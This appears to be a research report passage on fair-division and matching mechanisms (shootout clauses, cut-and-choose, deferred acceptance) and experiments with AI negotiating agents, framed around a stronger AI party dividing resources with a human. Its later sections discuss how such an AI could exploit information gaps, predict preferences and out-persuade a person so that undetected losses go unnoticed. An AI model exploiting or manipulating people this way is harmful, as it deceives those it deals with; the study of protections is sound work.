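Often, though, a business is worth roughly the same to either partner, and one of them knows how much. A managing partner may have seen the order book when an investor has not. Brooks, Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?*, analyse this case. Suppose the business is worth $x$ while the two own it jointly and $x+a$ once either becomes sole owner. S knows $x$ and H doesn't. If S names a price $p$ for a half share and H tosses a coin to decide whether to buy or sell, H expects

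$$\tfrac12(x+a-p)+\tfrac12\,p=\frac{x+a}{2}$$

The price cancels out, so H and S each get exactly half the true value on average, whatever price S names and even though H doesn't know the true value. S therefore has no reason to name a misleading price. In the equilibrium that Brooks and colleagues describe, S names half the true value and H is equally willing to buy or sell.

Unlike a coin toss over a cake, this one loses H nothing on average, because both sides want the same thing.

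The position is much worse for H if H has to name the price. S will buy if the business is worth more than H's price implies and sell if it is worth less. Landeo and Spier (2013), in *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships*, use a business whose value is equally likely to be anything from 400 to 1,000, with another 200 to be gained from sole ownership. Their formulas give these expected payoffs:

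| Who names the price | H expects | S expects |
|---|---|---|
| S, who knows the value | 450 | 450 |
| H, who doesn't | 375 | 525 |
| Nobody, so joint ownership continues | 350 | 350 |

Each side would prefer the other to go first, and if both wait, the deadlock may continue. Landeo and Spier tested this with 36 students. Half played under a rule that made the informed owner name the price, and the other half played under a rule that let either owner volunteer to name it.

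The uninformed owners averaged 453 tokens when the informed owner had to name the price and 389 when either owner could volunteer to name it. Under the second rule, nobody volunteered in 24% of cases. When uninformed owners named a price, the informed owners mostly sold if the business was worth less than the price implied and bought if it was worth more. The experiment had only one session for each rule, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction agrees with the theory.

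### Who should have to name it

In *Kinzie v. Dells* (2010), a dispute between deadlocked business owners, a Canadian judge said that a court normally orders the party best placed to value the business to make the first offer. Landeo and Spier (2013), in *Irreconcilable Differences*, compared this arrangement with an auction in which both owners simultaneously offer to buy each other out. In their experiment, making the informed owner name the price gave fairer results than the auction.

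A court can do this because it sees the dispute after it has arisen. Partners who write a shootout clause years earlier usually can't tell which of them will know more when they fall out, and most clauses don't specify who takes the role.

The advice depends on what S knows. If S knows the business's value to H, S can hold H to about half of that value, as in the earlier example of a shootout with private values. If both parties' values are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, H averages 0.25 when S names the price and about 0.27 when H does. H is now slightly better off naming the price, which reverses the advice. A court that assigns the first offer to the "better-informed" party needs to ask whether that party knows more about the asset or about the other owner, and a system like S might well know more about both.

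Brooks and colleagues also consider a difference in ability, where the better-informed partner is the only one who can produce the extra value $a$. Using Landeo and Spier's numbers, suppose the business is worth 700 to H in any case and 900 to S as sole owner. S names a price of 350 for a half share. H gets 350 whether it buys or sells, the same as its share under joint ownership, while S gets 550 if H sells. In equilibrium, H sells about 61% of the time.

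In this case, H keeps its half of the original value and S gets the entire gain. H would still do worse by naming the price itself. Across the whole range of values from 400 to 1,000, H's best price would bring it about 308 on average, compared with 350 if S names the price.

A shootout also protects only a partner who can afford to buy. Suppose a business is worth 100 to H and S names a price of 20. H could buy and be 80 better off, but if H can't raise 20 in time, it must sell for 20, even though the procedure nominally guarantees it 50. In *Judicial Resolution of Business Deadlock* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2013), Landeo and Spier warn that unequal information, capabilities and finances can each make shootouts unfair. They suggest courts give the parties enough time to find outside money.

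### Going around the clause

Partners rarely use these clauses. Brooks and colleagues cite a survey of American real-estate investment trusts in which all 33 respondents had shootout clauses in their agreements, and 82% said they rarely or never used them. The occasion may seldom arise, but theory suggests another reason, which is that a partner can sometimes get more by making a simple offer. Suppose a business is worth nothing under joint ownership and $2 to a single owner. A partner who names a buy-or-sell price can secure only $1. If the same partner instead offers a penny for the other's half, and the other's only alternative is deadlock, the partner making the offer gets nearly the whole $2.

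Brooks and colleagues gave 116 students this choice over 16 rounds of an experiment. The business was worth either 150 or 400, and sole ownership added another 100. When both partners knew the value, over 90% of offers were simple offers to buy or to sell. Uninformed partners made simple offers 84% of the time, and informed partners did so 62% or 72% of the time, depending on the value.

These offers often failed. Even when both partners knew the business's value, 15% of pairs remained in joint ownership and lost the extra 100. When an uninformed partner made the offer and the business was worth 400, 51% of pairs did.

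Once simple offers were possible, uninformed partners averaged about 134 tokens whether they spoke first or second, and informed partners averaged 147 to 150. These averages weight the two business values by their probabilities. An equal split without any deadlocks would have given each partner 156.

The Danish brewer Carlsberg seems to have made a similar calculation. It shared a Russian brewing venture with the British company Scottish & Newcastle under an agreement with a shootout clause. Carlsberg joined Heineken in a bid for all of Scottish & Newcastle instead of naming a price for the venture. Scottish & Newcastle's representative on the venture complained that Carlsberg hoped to get it "on the cheap". Scottish & Newcastle claimed a breach of the agreement but accepted a takeover offer in 2008, after months of costly negotiation. A fair procedure does little to protect H if S can make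 a different kind of offer.

### Dividing the seabed

International law uses a form of cut-and-choose for deep-sea mining. Under Annex III, Article 8 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* quotes, an applicant must propose an area large and valuable enough for two mining operations and divide it into two parts of equal estimated commercial value. The International Seabed Authority then reserves one part for its own mining arm, the Enterprise, or for joint activities with developing states, and the applicant mines the other. Kyropoulou and her co-authors knew of no other modern use of a cake-cutting procedure.

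The applicant is the cutter and will often know more about the minerals than the Authority does. This knowledge concerns common value, since a rich deposit is worth more to either side. By the same reasoning as for shootouts, the better-informed party should make the division, and the Authority could get half the value on average by choosing at random.

The protection weakens if the applicant can influence the choice. Suppose one part is really worth 60 and the other 40. If the Authority picks at random, both sides average 50. But if it relies on the applicant's surveys, and these make the poorer part look slightly better, the Authority reserves the part worth 40 and the applicant keeps the one worth 60. To avoid this, the Authority needs to do its own survey or choose at random. This is a prediction based on incentives, not a record of what applicants have done.

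### Opponents who were no cleverer

In all these experiments, the stronger side had better information but was no more intelligent. The informed owners in Landeo and Spier's experiment were students who had received a number from the computer. When they had to name the price, they averaged about 409 tokens, while the less-informed owners averaged 453. A party that calculated properly would have expected to do at least as well as its opponent.

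The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how much surplus S could take. Average human payoffs understate that amount, and the theoretical maximum for an informed cutter is a safer estimate. The experiments are a better guide to H's behavior. People usually pick the better of two pieces, but many abandon a safe cut when they think they can do better, and a stronger opponent might encourage them to try.

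Kyropoulou and her co-authors also didn't let subjects talk to each other, and the screen showed each subject exactly what every part of the cake was worth to them. H's nearly perfect record as a chooser depends on knowing those values, and outside the laboratory S could use its abilities to argue with H about what H should want.

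## Do truthful rules protect less able people?

The cake-cutting experiments compared manipulable rules with one another, so they can't show whether a truthful rule would have helped the weaker players. School admissions provide a better test. Cities have used both a rule that rewards strategic reports and one under which a family can never do better than by reporting its preferences honestly. Researchers have also compared both rules in laboratory experiments that measured participants' reasoning ability.

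### Two ways to assign school places

Under both rules, each family ranks the schools, and each school has a priority order over the children, based on things like distance from home and whether a sibling already attends.

Immediate acceptance, also known as the Boston mechanism, works as follows:

1. Each family applies to its first choice. Each school admits applicants in order of priority until it is full, and these places are final.
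2. Families without a place apply to their second choice, which can admit them only if it has seats left.
3. The process continues down the lists until every child has a place.

Deferred acceptance follows the same steps, but no place is final until the end. If a child applies to a full school and has higher priority than a child already placed there, the school drops its lowest-priority child, and that child's family applies to the next school on its list.

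If a family's first-choice school rejects its child under immediate acceptance, its second choice may already be full of children who ranked that school first, even if they have lower priority. Under deferred acceptance, the child can still displace those with lower priority, so the family loses nothing by ranking a popular school first. Dubins and Freedman in 1981 and Roth in 1982 proved that deferred acceptance is truthful for families.

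### Sincere and sophisticated families

Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, give an example with three families and three one-seat schools. School A gives priority to family 2, then 1, then 3. School B gives priority to family 3, then 2, then 1. School C takes whoever is left.

| Family | Order of preference | Immediate acceptance, all honest | Immediate acceptance, family 1 ranks A first | Deferred acceptance |
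|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, A, C | C | A | A |
| 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 3 | A, B, C | A | C | B |

If everyone is honest, immediate acceptance gives family 3 its first choice, A, and family 1 gets C. But family 1 can do better by ranking A first, because it has priority over family 3 there. Family 3 then loses A and finds B full, so it gets its last choice. Under deferred acceptance, it gets B, where it has the highest priority.

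Pathak and Sönmez's theorem covers any number of schools and families. Sincere families rank schools honestly, while sophisticated families submit whatever ranking gets them the best result given what the others submit. In equilibrium, immediate acceptance produces the same assignments as if each sincere family had lower priority than every sophisticated family at all schools except its own first choice. In the equilibrium that is best for the sophisticated families, each of them does at least as well as under deferred acceptance. There can be other equilibria, but in simulations with Boston data the choice of equilibrium affected less than one student on average.

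Boston used immediate acceptance to assign school places from 1999 to 2005. A parents' group of about 180 members advised people either to put an undersubscribed school first or to follow a popular first choice with a safe second one. Other families didn't know this. Nearly 20% of students listed two oversubscribed schools as their top two choices, and 27% of those students got no school on their list. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues show that many unassigned students could have got a school they had listed by using a different strategy.

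When Boston switched to deferred acceptance in 2005, its officials argued that a strategyproof rule "levels the playing field" for parents who don't strategize well. The leader of a parents' group opposed the change.

However, sincere families don't always lose under immediate acceptance, the manipulable rule. A sincere family can gain at the expense of other sincere families that rank the same school lower. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) finds that in large random markets where many children have equal priority, many sincere students may prefer immediate acceptance and many sophisticated ones may prefer deferred acceptance, though the reverse can also hold.

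### The ability gap in the laboratory

Basteck and Mantovani (2018), in *Cognitive ability and games of school choice*, tested both rules on people instead of assuming that some were sophisticated. Groups of 16 competed for 16 seats at four schools. Subjects first took a Raven test, a standard measure of analytic intelligence that involves completing visual patterns. They then applied to schools in ten rounds, five with each of two sets of payoffs. A lottery broke ties.

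In the first set of payoffs, schools A and B were everyone's favourites, C was worth less, and D was worth nothing. A and B usually filled in the first round of applications, so someone who honestly ranked A, B, C wasted their second choice on B and might find C full too. Ranking C second was nearly always the best reply.

Basteck and Mantovani (2021), in *Aiding Applicants*, report the figures for immediate acceptance. They also tested a remedy, telling subjects how many people had ranked each school first in the previous round. The table compares subjects above and below the median Raven score.

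| Advantage of the abler half under immediate acceptance | First payoffs | Second payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra earnings, no information | 10.2% | 4.9% |
| Extra earnings, with information | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| Best replies, no information | 4.3 times as many | 2.3 times as many |
| Best replies, with information | 1.7 times as many | 1.2 times as many |

Without the information, the less able half also ended up at the worst school more often. With the first payoffs, school C admitted 37% more high-ability students than school D.

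In the 2018 experiment, deferred acceptance produced smaller differences in payoffs and a more even mix of abilities across schools than immediate acceptance did. This is the most direct evidence that a truthful rule helps less able people. But average payoffs were also lower under deferred acceptance.

The information helped people find best replies but did not significantly shrink the earnings gap between more and less able people. With the first payoffs, the least able fifth fell further behind the most able fifth. Telling H more about S's past choices could have the same effect if H can't work out what to do with the information.

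### Misreporting when honesty is best

Under a truthful rule, people can't gain by misreporting their preferences, but many still do. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) reports that truth-telling rates under one such rule, deferred acceptance, ranged from 16% to over 90% in earlier experiments. In the paper's own experiment, 324 parents and 216 students ranked seven schools once and earned £55 if they got their favourite. Only 26% of the parents ranked the schools honestly under deferred acceptance, although 88% had passed a quiz on how it worked.

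They also tested two manipulable rules. One adjusts deferred acceptance to make it more efficient, and the other minimises the sum of the ranks families give their assigned schools.

| Rule | Parents who were honest | Harmed by their own misreport | Gained from it | Average loss of those harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 26% | 13% | 0% | 2.4 places |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | 29% | 27% | 0% | 1.8 places |
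| Rank-minimising rule | 23% | 41% | 6% | 2.4 places |

Averaged over all parents, the loss is about 0.3 places on a list of seven under deferred acceptance and about one place under the rank-minimising rule. People were no more honest under deferred acceptance, so it protected them mainly by making their mistakes harmless.

Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Ortega (2026), in *School Choice with Appeals*, found the same in an experiment with 1,022 people. Under deferred acceptance, about 92% of untruthful reports didn't change the assignment of the person who made them, and the rest all made it worse. Under immediate acceptance, almost two thirds changed the person's assignment, more often for the worse than for the better.

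Freer and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a 12-question Raven test were more likely to misreport, with the odds of honesty falling by about 10% for each additional correct answer. Yet under deferred acceptance, higher scorers got slightly better places, by about 0.07 of a rank per correct answer. A truthful rule can therefore leave a small gap in outcomes between more and less able people even when no lie can help, perhaps because more able people make less damaging mistakes.

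Students and parents misreported their preferences about equally often under deferred acceptance, but students made elementary errors more often. When their priority guaranteed them a seat at their favourite school, 33% of students did not rank it first, compared with 4% of parents. Both groups often moved a school down the list because they thought they couldn't get in.

People also misreport their preferences outside the laboratory. Rees-Jones and Skowronek's 2018 study of the American match between young doctors and hospitals suggests that some doctors do so even though the procedure is strategyproof. Such errors are harder to measure in real admissions because records include what a person submitted but usually not what they wanted.

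Cerrone and colleagues also tested appeals, which English families can file against rejections by schools they ranked above the one they got. When subjects could appeal successfully against any violation of their priority, honesty under immediate acceptance rose from 28% to 39%, because ranking an ambitious school first had become less risky. But subjects failed to file about three in ten of the profitable appeals that were certain to succeed. People can miss out on a guarantee they have to claim, just as H can miss out on its guaranteed share by taking the wrong piece.

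### When the best move is obvious

In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard, obvious strategyproofness. A rule meets it if, from the first point where a lie would differ from honesty, the worst possible result of honesty is at least as good as the best possible result of the lie. Someone who can't work through every possible move by the others can still see that honesty is best.

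A sealed-bid second-price auction, where the winner pays only the second-highest bid, shows the difference. Suppose H values the item at 10. The worst result of bidding 10 is losing and gaining nothing, while the best result of bidding 11 is winning at a price of 1, a gain of 9. The lie looks better on this comparison, and H has to reason further to see that it isn't. Bidding 10 would also have won at a price of 1, and bidding 11 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 10 and 11, in which case H pays more than the item is worth to it.

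In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. If H drops out at 6, it gains nothing, but if it stays in and plans to leave at 10, it can't lose and may gain. Above 10, H can only lose money by staying in. At each price, H can see what to do without thinking about the other bidders' strategies.

Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, cite evidence from Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch that merely presenting a sealed-bid auction as an ascending one can help people see that honesty is best. But deferred acceptance has an obviously strategyproof version only for rare kinds of school priorities, so this approach won't work for most school admissions.

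### Which division rules are obviously truthful

Some fair-division rules meet Li's standard. One gives each party half of each flavour, so nobody has to choose anything. Tossing a coin to decide who picks first also meets it, provided the toss comes before anyone chooses. The winner then takes its favourite half of the cake, and nothing that happens later can change what the winner gets.

In cut-and-choose, the chooser's best move is obvious, but the cutter's best move isn't truthful. This is a reason for H to be the chooser, apart from the question of who gets the surplus.

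Partial allocation, which discards part of each share, is truthful but not obviously so. An honest person may get as little as 0.25, while S got 0.397 by lying in the earlier example. S would have got more by being honest against the same opponent, but a person has to calculate to see this.

The two trays also fail, even though each party picks from a fixed menu (any half of its own tray). An honest H may get only 0.5. If H lies by taking only 90% of the chocolate on its tray and some vanilla, it gets 0.33 from its own tray and could get as much as 0.35 from S's, for a total of 0.68.

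Requiring each party to take one whole flavour from its tray is a small change that solves the problem on this cake. The worst total from an honest pick is then 0.5, which is also the best total from the wrong pick, so honesty is obviously best for both. Another solution is to let S pick first and show H what S left. H's pick then determines the rest of its share, so H can take what it likes best. S's choice is no simpler than before, but S doesn't need a simpler one.

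*Obvious Strategy-proofness with Respect to a Partition* (2024) cites a 2023 result by Arribillaga, Massó and Neme that all sequential allotment rules are obviously strategyproof. These rules divide a good made up of identical units, such as hours of computing time, among parties who each have a favourite amount and like an amount less the further it is from that favourite.

Suppose again that there are 100 hours, of which H wants 30 and S wants 80. Each starts with 50, and each in turn says whether it wants more or fewer. Hours move only if their answers are opposite. They then go one at a time from the party that wants fewer to the party that wants more, until either says stop. H stops the transfer when H has 30 and S has 70. Until then, H can't lose by letting the transfer continue, because it can stop it at any time. Neither party can end up worse off than with an equal split, and H doesn't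 need to know what S wants.

When goods arrive over time, making a rule fairer can give people a reason to be untruthful. *Online Fair Division* (2015) studies food banks and describes strategyproofness as desirable partly because it stops anyone from gaining at the expense of less sophisticated participants. Its LIKE rule, which gives each item at random to one of those who ask for it, is strategyproof. A second version favours those who have received fewer items so far. Participants may then gain by refusing an item now to improve their chances of getting a better one later, although this can't happen with two participants who value every item at either 0 or 1.

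Requiring a truthful rule to also be Pareto efficient leaves little room for fairness. The only rule that meets both requirements is to have the parties pick in a fixed order. This makes each party's best move obvious, but *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations* (2022) calls it arguably the most unfair allocation rule.

### Describing a rule as a menu

When a rule can't meet Li's standard, a better description may still show people why honesty is safe. Gonczarowski and colleagues propose menu descriptions, which explain a rule to one person in two steps. The first step uses only the other people's reports to determine her menu, which is the set of results she could get. The second gives her the result on that menu that she ranked highest. Since her report can't change the menu, she can't do better than ranking the options honestly.

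For deferred acceptance, the first step is to run the procedure without her, with the schools making the offers. Her menu is every school that would prefer her to the child it got in this trial run, or that has a free place. In Pathak and Sönmez's example, the trial run without family 3 gives A to family 1, gives B to family 2 and leaves C empty. School A prefers family 1 to family 3, but B prefers family 3 to family 2, so family 3's menu is B and C, and it gets B. Family 3 could not add A to its menu by changing its form.

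Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, tested this approach on 542 people. Each received one of five explanations, then played ten rounds against three computer players and answered questions about whether misreporting could help.

| Explanation | Score on truthfulness questions | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|
| General outline only | 54% | 48% |
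| The usual steps of deferred acceptance | 56% | 56% |
| All the steps, as a menu description | 58% | 50% |
| Textbook definition of truthfulness | 62% | 53% |
| Short menu description, without how to compute the menu | 71% | 59% |

Learning how the procedure worked did little to help people understand that it was truthful. Of those given the usual explanation, 76% correctly worked out an assignment at the first attempt, but the group scored hardly better on understanding truthfulness than people who had seen only the outline. The short menu description led to the best scores on truthfulness, but it had only a small effect on how people played.

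Individual understanding mattered more. People who scored above about 75 to 80% on the truthfulness questions mostly ranked the prizes honestly in 80 to 100% of rounds. Below that level, people ranked honestly in around 50% of rounds, with little difference between lower and higher scores. The descriptions seem to work when someone fully understands the point, and a partial explanation may not change what they do.

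More recent work suggests combining the two kinds of explanation. Gonczarowski and colleagues report that Katuščák and Kittsteiner found promising results for a full menu description with a short summary in a 2025 experiment. The experiment used top trading cycles, another truthful matching rule, in which participants trade the places where they have priority.

Plain advice is simpler still, and Basteck and Mantovani cite a 2018 experiment by Guillen and Hakimov in which directly advising people on the best strategy led more of them to use it. A year earlier, the same two researchers had found that showing people their opponents' mistakes could lead them to make more mistakes themselves. Advice also depends on trust, and S would have more to gain from misleading H than a school authority usually has from misleading a family. With a menu description, H at least knows to check whether its own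 report can change the menu, but it would still need someone independent to confirm that the rule works as described.

### From school places to a shared resource

Some of this evidence should carry over to a division between H and S. S could probably gain more from a manipulable rule than the laboratory gap under immediate acceptance suggests. When subjects had no information about past applications, only about a fifth of all reports were best replies, so even the abler half usually failed to give one. S would rarely miss its best reply. On the chocolate and vanilla cake, an informed S gets 57% more than H under cut-and-choose.

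But a manipulable school rule can do more damage than a manipulable division rule. Immediate acceptance guarantees no minimum, so the sincere family in the example got its last choice. Under a proportional rule, an honest H can lose only the surplus above the guaranteed share. Replacing a manipulable rule with a truthful one would matter less for H than it did for Boston's sincere families, and a truthful rule without a guarantee could leave H worse off.

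H also can't count on its mistakes being harmless. A family that moves an unattainable school down its list often gets the same place. With two parties and two flavours, a mistake is much less likely to have no effect. If H picks the wrong flavour from its tray, it loses 0.2 whichever flavour S picks.

On the other hand, H's task is much easier. Choosers in the cake-cutting experiments took the better of two pieces more than nine times in ten, while most parents misreported a ranking of seven schools under a truthful rule. A rule that has H pick between bundles it can see should therefore protect it better than one that requires a complete valuation, even if both are truthful in theory. No experiment in this report tested that comparison directly with an opponent like S.

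S's own behavior is also uncertain. Among people, those with higher ability tended to be less honest under deferred acceptance, but language models may differ. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) found that models acting for people reported their preferences truthfully much more often than human subjects had in comparable settings. However, the models were not always more honest under top trading cycles, which is truthful, than under the efficiency-adjusted version of deferred acceptance, which isn't. Their honesty therefore can't have come only from working out that lying wouldn't help.

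## Trials with AI agents of unequal ability

Experimenters can give two people AI agents of different strength, creating a gap in ability that they couldn't create between the people themselves. Several recent studies have done this or something similar. Nearly all let the agents bargain freely, so they show how a stronger party does when no rule guarantees the weaker one a share.

### A market run by agents

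*Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long trial in December 2025 in which 69 employees of the AI developer Anthropic let its model Claude buy and sell belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices. Each person's agent then had \$100 to spend, and the agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting the people they represented.

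The company ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, a frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants didn't know about this difference until after the final survey. People exchanged goods in only one of the markets, where everyone had Opus and the agents made 186 deals worth just over \$4,000.

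People received their models at random, and the same people offered the same goods in every market, so the effect of the model is unusually easy to isolate. The last column of the table gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the models made no difference.

| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Probability under chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
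| Chance that an item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | +\$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | −\$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with deals, on a scale of 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The median price was \$12, so using a weaker agent, whether to buy or to sell, changed the price by about a fifth of the median. In one case, a seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for \$38 when Haiku was the selling agent and \$65 when Opus was.

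The price effects may be somewhat overestimated. Anthropic points out that the completed deals were not a random sample, so Opus may have found better opportunities as well as bargained better. Differences in the goods probably explain much of the gap between the average price when Opus sold to Haiku (\$24.18) and when Opus sold to Opus (\$18.63). When Anthropic compared sales of the same items, Haiku paid only \$2.45 more than Opus did.

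Owners couldn't make up for a weak agent by telling it to be tough. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on the chance of a sale, or on the price paid by buyers who gave them. Aggressive sellers got higher prices, but almost entirely because they had asked for more to begin with.

### Losses that people don't notice

Participants rated the fairness of their deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning balanced. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05, and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06.

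Participants also saw their results from all four markets and ranked them. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily be due to chance, but the group was too small to rule out a real preference for Opus.

Many protections work only if the loser complains, so they don't help a loser who thinks the deal was balanced. Families have to file their own appeals over school places, and a court hears a dispute between business partners only when one of them brings it. H's threat to toss a coin works only if H can tell when S has taken too much.

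A proportional rule would give H even less evidence of a loss. H has its half and doesn't prefer S's piece, so it would have to learn what S values to find out that it might have had 0.7. Anthropic detected the losses in its market by comparing many deals across randomly assigned agents. An auditor could do the same without waiting for complaints, but would need many similar divisions.

*Project Deal* is indirect evidence about S and H. The agents bargained freely, without a division procedure. The participants were volunteers who traded with colleagues for small sums. The developer of both models also designed and analysed the test. The gap in ability between two Claude models of the same generation is probably much smaller than the gap between a person and S.

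### Unequal models in other negotiations

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found a similar pattern in simulated consumer sales. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, those with more parameters got better deals both as buyers and as sellers. The choice of seller model mattered more than the choice of buyer model.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that greater strength reliably helped only within one developer's family of models. Replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini lowered the buyer's share of the surplus from 37.9% to 35.2% against the same seller. But Qwen's flagship model, though highly capable in other respects, kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to other developers' flagships.

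More seriously, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the strongest. An automatic check that rejects any such contract would prevent this. It would guarantee only that nobody ends up worse off than with no deal, which is much less than the share cut-and-choose guarantees.

Conversation also affected how the agents split the surplus. When they could exchange only numerical offers, the buyer's share with GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while the seller's share rose with some of Google's models. A procedure in which one party divides and the other chooses replaces conversation, so it removes this source of advantage for either side.

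### Knowing the other side's priorities

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether knowing the other side's preferences helps a model bargain. Two copies of an open Qwen model from 2025 negotiated ten terms of a car deal, such as price, colour and warranty. Before some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The table gives average payoffs, where 0 is the point at which a party would walk away and 1 is its ideal deal.

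| Who knows the other's priorities | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained and the seller's payoff fell, though with 100 negotiations per condition the fall could be due to chance. In its written reasoning, the seller often identified the buyer's priorities correctly, but it tended to concede on them without getting enough in return. The final price depended much more on the first price named than on how much either side cared about price. Requiring each agent to state what it would give and what it wanted in exchange didn't make the deals more efficient.

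The students who saw a program's preferences and still cut the cake badly had a similar difficulty. But neither result should reassure H much. A negotiator has to coordinate concessions over many turns, while a cutter needs only one calculation to turn H's valuation into the best cut. A model that uses information poorly when bargaining could still cut right beside H's midpoint.

### People against AI

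There is little evidence on how people do when they bargain with an AI. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) gave the same trading game to people, language models and Bayesian agents (programs that update probabilities as they learn). The Bayesian agents bargained aggressively and often rejected offers, people made concessions out of fairness, and the language models accepted most offers. This comparison doesn't show what happens when a person faces a stronger opponent.

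*When LLM Agents Negotiate* cites a 2026 study by Chen and Huang in which human retailers bargained with AI suppliers. The results were in many ways like those of bargaining between people, but the models behaved consistently only when they were given a minimum profit. Hoshino and colleagues cite an experiment by Dvorak and co-authors with 3,552 participants, who were less fair and less trusting when they knew the other player was a language model. H might therefore bargain harder against S than against a person, but that wouldn't help H understand what S was doing.

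### AI agents under formal rules

No published study appears to have tested a person against a much stronger AI under a formal fair-division rule, or to have had language models play cut-and-choose. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) covers a related subject, but it asks models to judge finished divisions of ten items among four parties, for example by saying whether they would swap their share for another.

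Several studies test language models under rules that always make honesty the best strategy. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) placed four older models in second-price auctions with three bidders. All four bid too low on average. In sealed bidding for items worth at most \$49, the worst model, Google's Gemma 3, bid an average of \$5.30 below its value. In an ascending auction, where the best move is obvious, its average error fell to \$0.30. More capable models already bid close to honestly, so the simpler format could improve their bids only slightly.

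The same four models also ranked schools under deferred acceptance. A short explanation of why honesty was safe reduced the average error in their rankings from 4.2% to 0.2%. Similar explanations had only a small effect on how people ranked their options. Prompting the models to plan through the rounds of the procedure made them play worse overall.

Models that look similar can behave very differently under a truthful rule. In an auction test in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), one small model bid exactly its true value in all 30 runs, and another did so only once. If H relied on the second model to report H's preferences, a truthful rule wouldn't ensure an honest report.

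Hoshino and colleagues also compared rules with free negotiation. They measured how often the result was stable, meaning that no two parties would both prefer each other to their current partners. Deferred acceptance produced a stable result in at least 86% of trials in every setting, while free negotiation between randomly paired agents never did so in more than 60%. Each trial used the same model for all parties, so the experiment shows that a rule can improve the overall result, but it doesn't test whether the rule protects a weaker party.

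### Predicting what a person wants

S's advantage in a division starts with predicting H's tastes. In a 2024 study, Park and co-authors built AI agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had each agent answer survey questions as its interviewee would. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the agents matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Agents built from demographic details alone reached about 70%, so a model can predict a good deal about a person it has never interviewed.

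However, survey answers are not the same as choices. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) argues that interviews bring out people's traits but not how they make decisions. It also cites a study by Deng and co-authors in which interviews that adapted to the person's answers predicted marketing ratings no better than a fixed questionnaire.

*Project Deal* gives an example of what a short interview can miss. One agent bought its owner the same model of snowboard he already had. The agent had judged his taste very well, but a second snowboard was presumably worth much less to him than the first.

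S can gain even from an uncertain guess about H's preferences. If S is only 80% sure that H prefers chocolate to vanilla and cuts the running cake at 0.5, it expects 0.62, which is more than it would get from an honest cut. H gets its favourite flavour whether or not S guessed right. To take most of H's surplus, S would need a close estimate of H's midpoint, and these studies don't measure how accurately a model can estimate it.

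### Changing what a person reports

S may also try to talk H into giving a different report. The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a preprint first posted in June. They set AI systems against human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of these, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

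The AI systems moved these ratings by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. Some of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. They matched it only when it had to write as briefly and slowly as a person. Without that limit, the AI averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds.

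Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. The number of false claims a persuader made had almost no effect on whether people felt the persuader had lied. H therefore couldn't count on spotting a misleading argument from S.

The AI also outperformed people when real money was involved. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

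Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading wouldn't help H in a single division, because S needs to influence H only until H submits its report.

These experiments concern policies and donations, not what a person would like for herself. People probably know their taste in chocolate better than their opinion of a policy. H's valuation of something unfamiliar, such as a new kind of computing resource, could be easier to shift. In the experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue.

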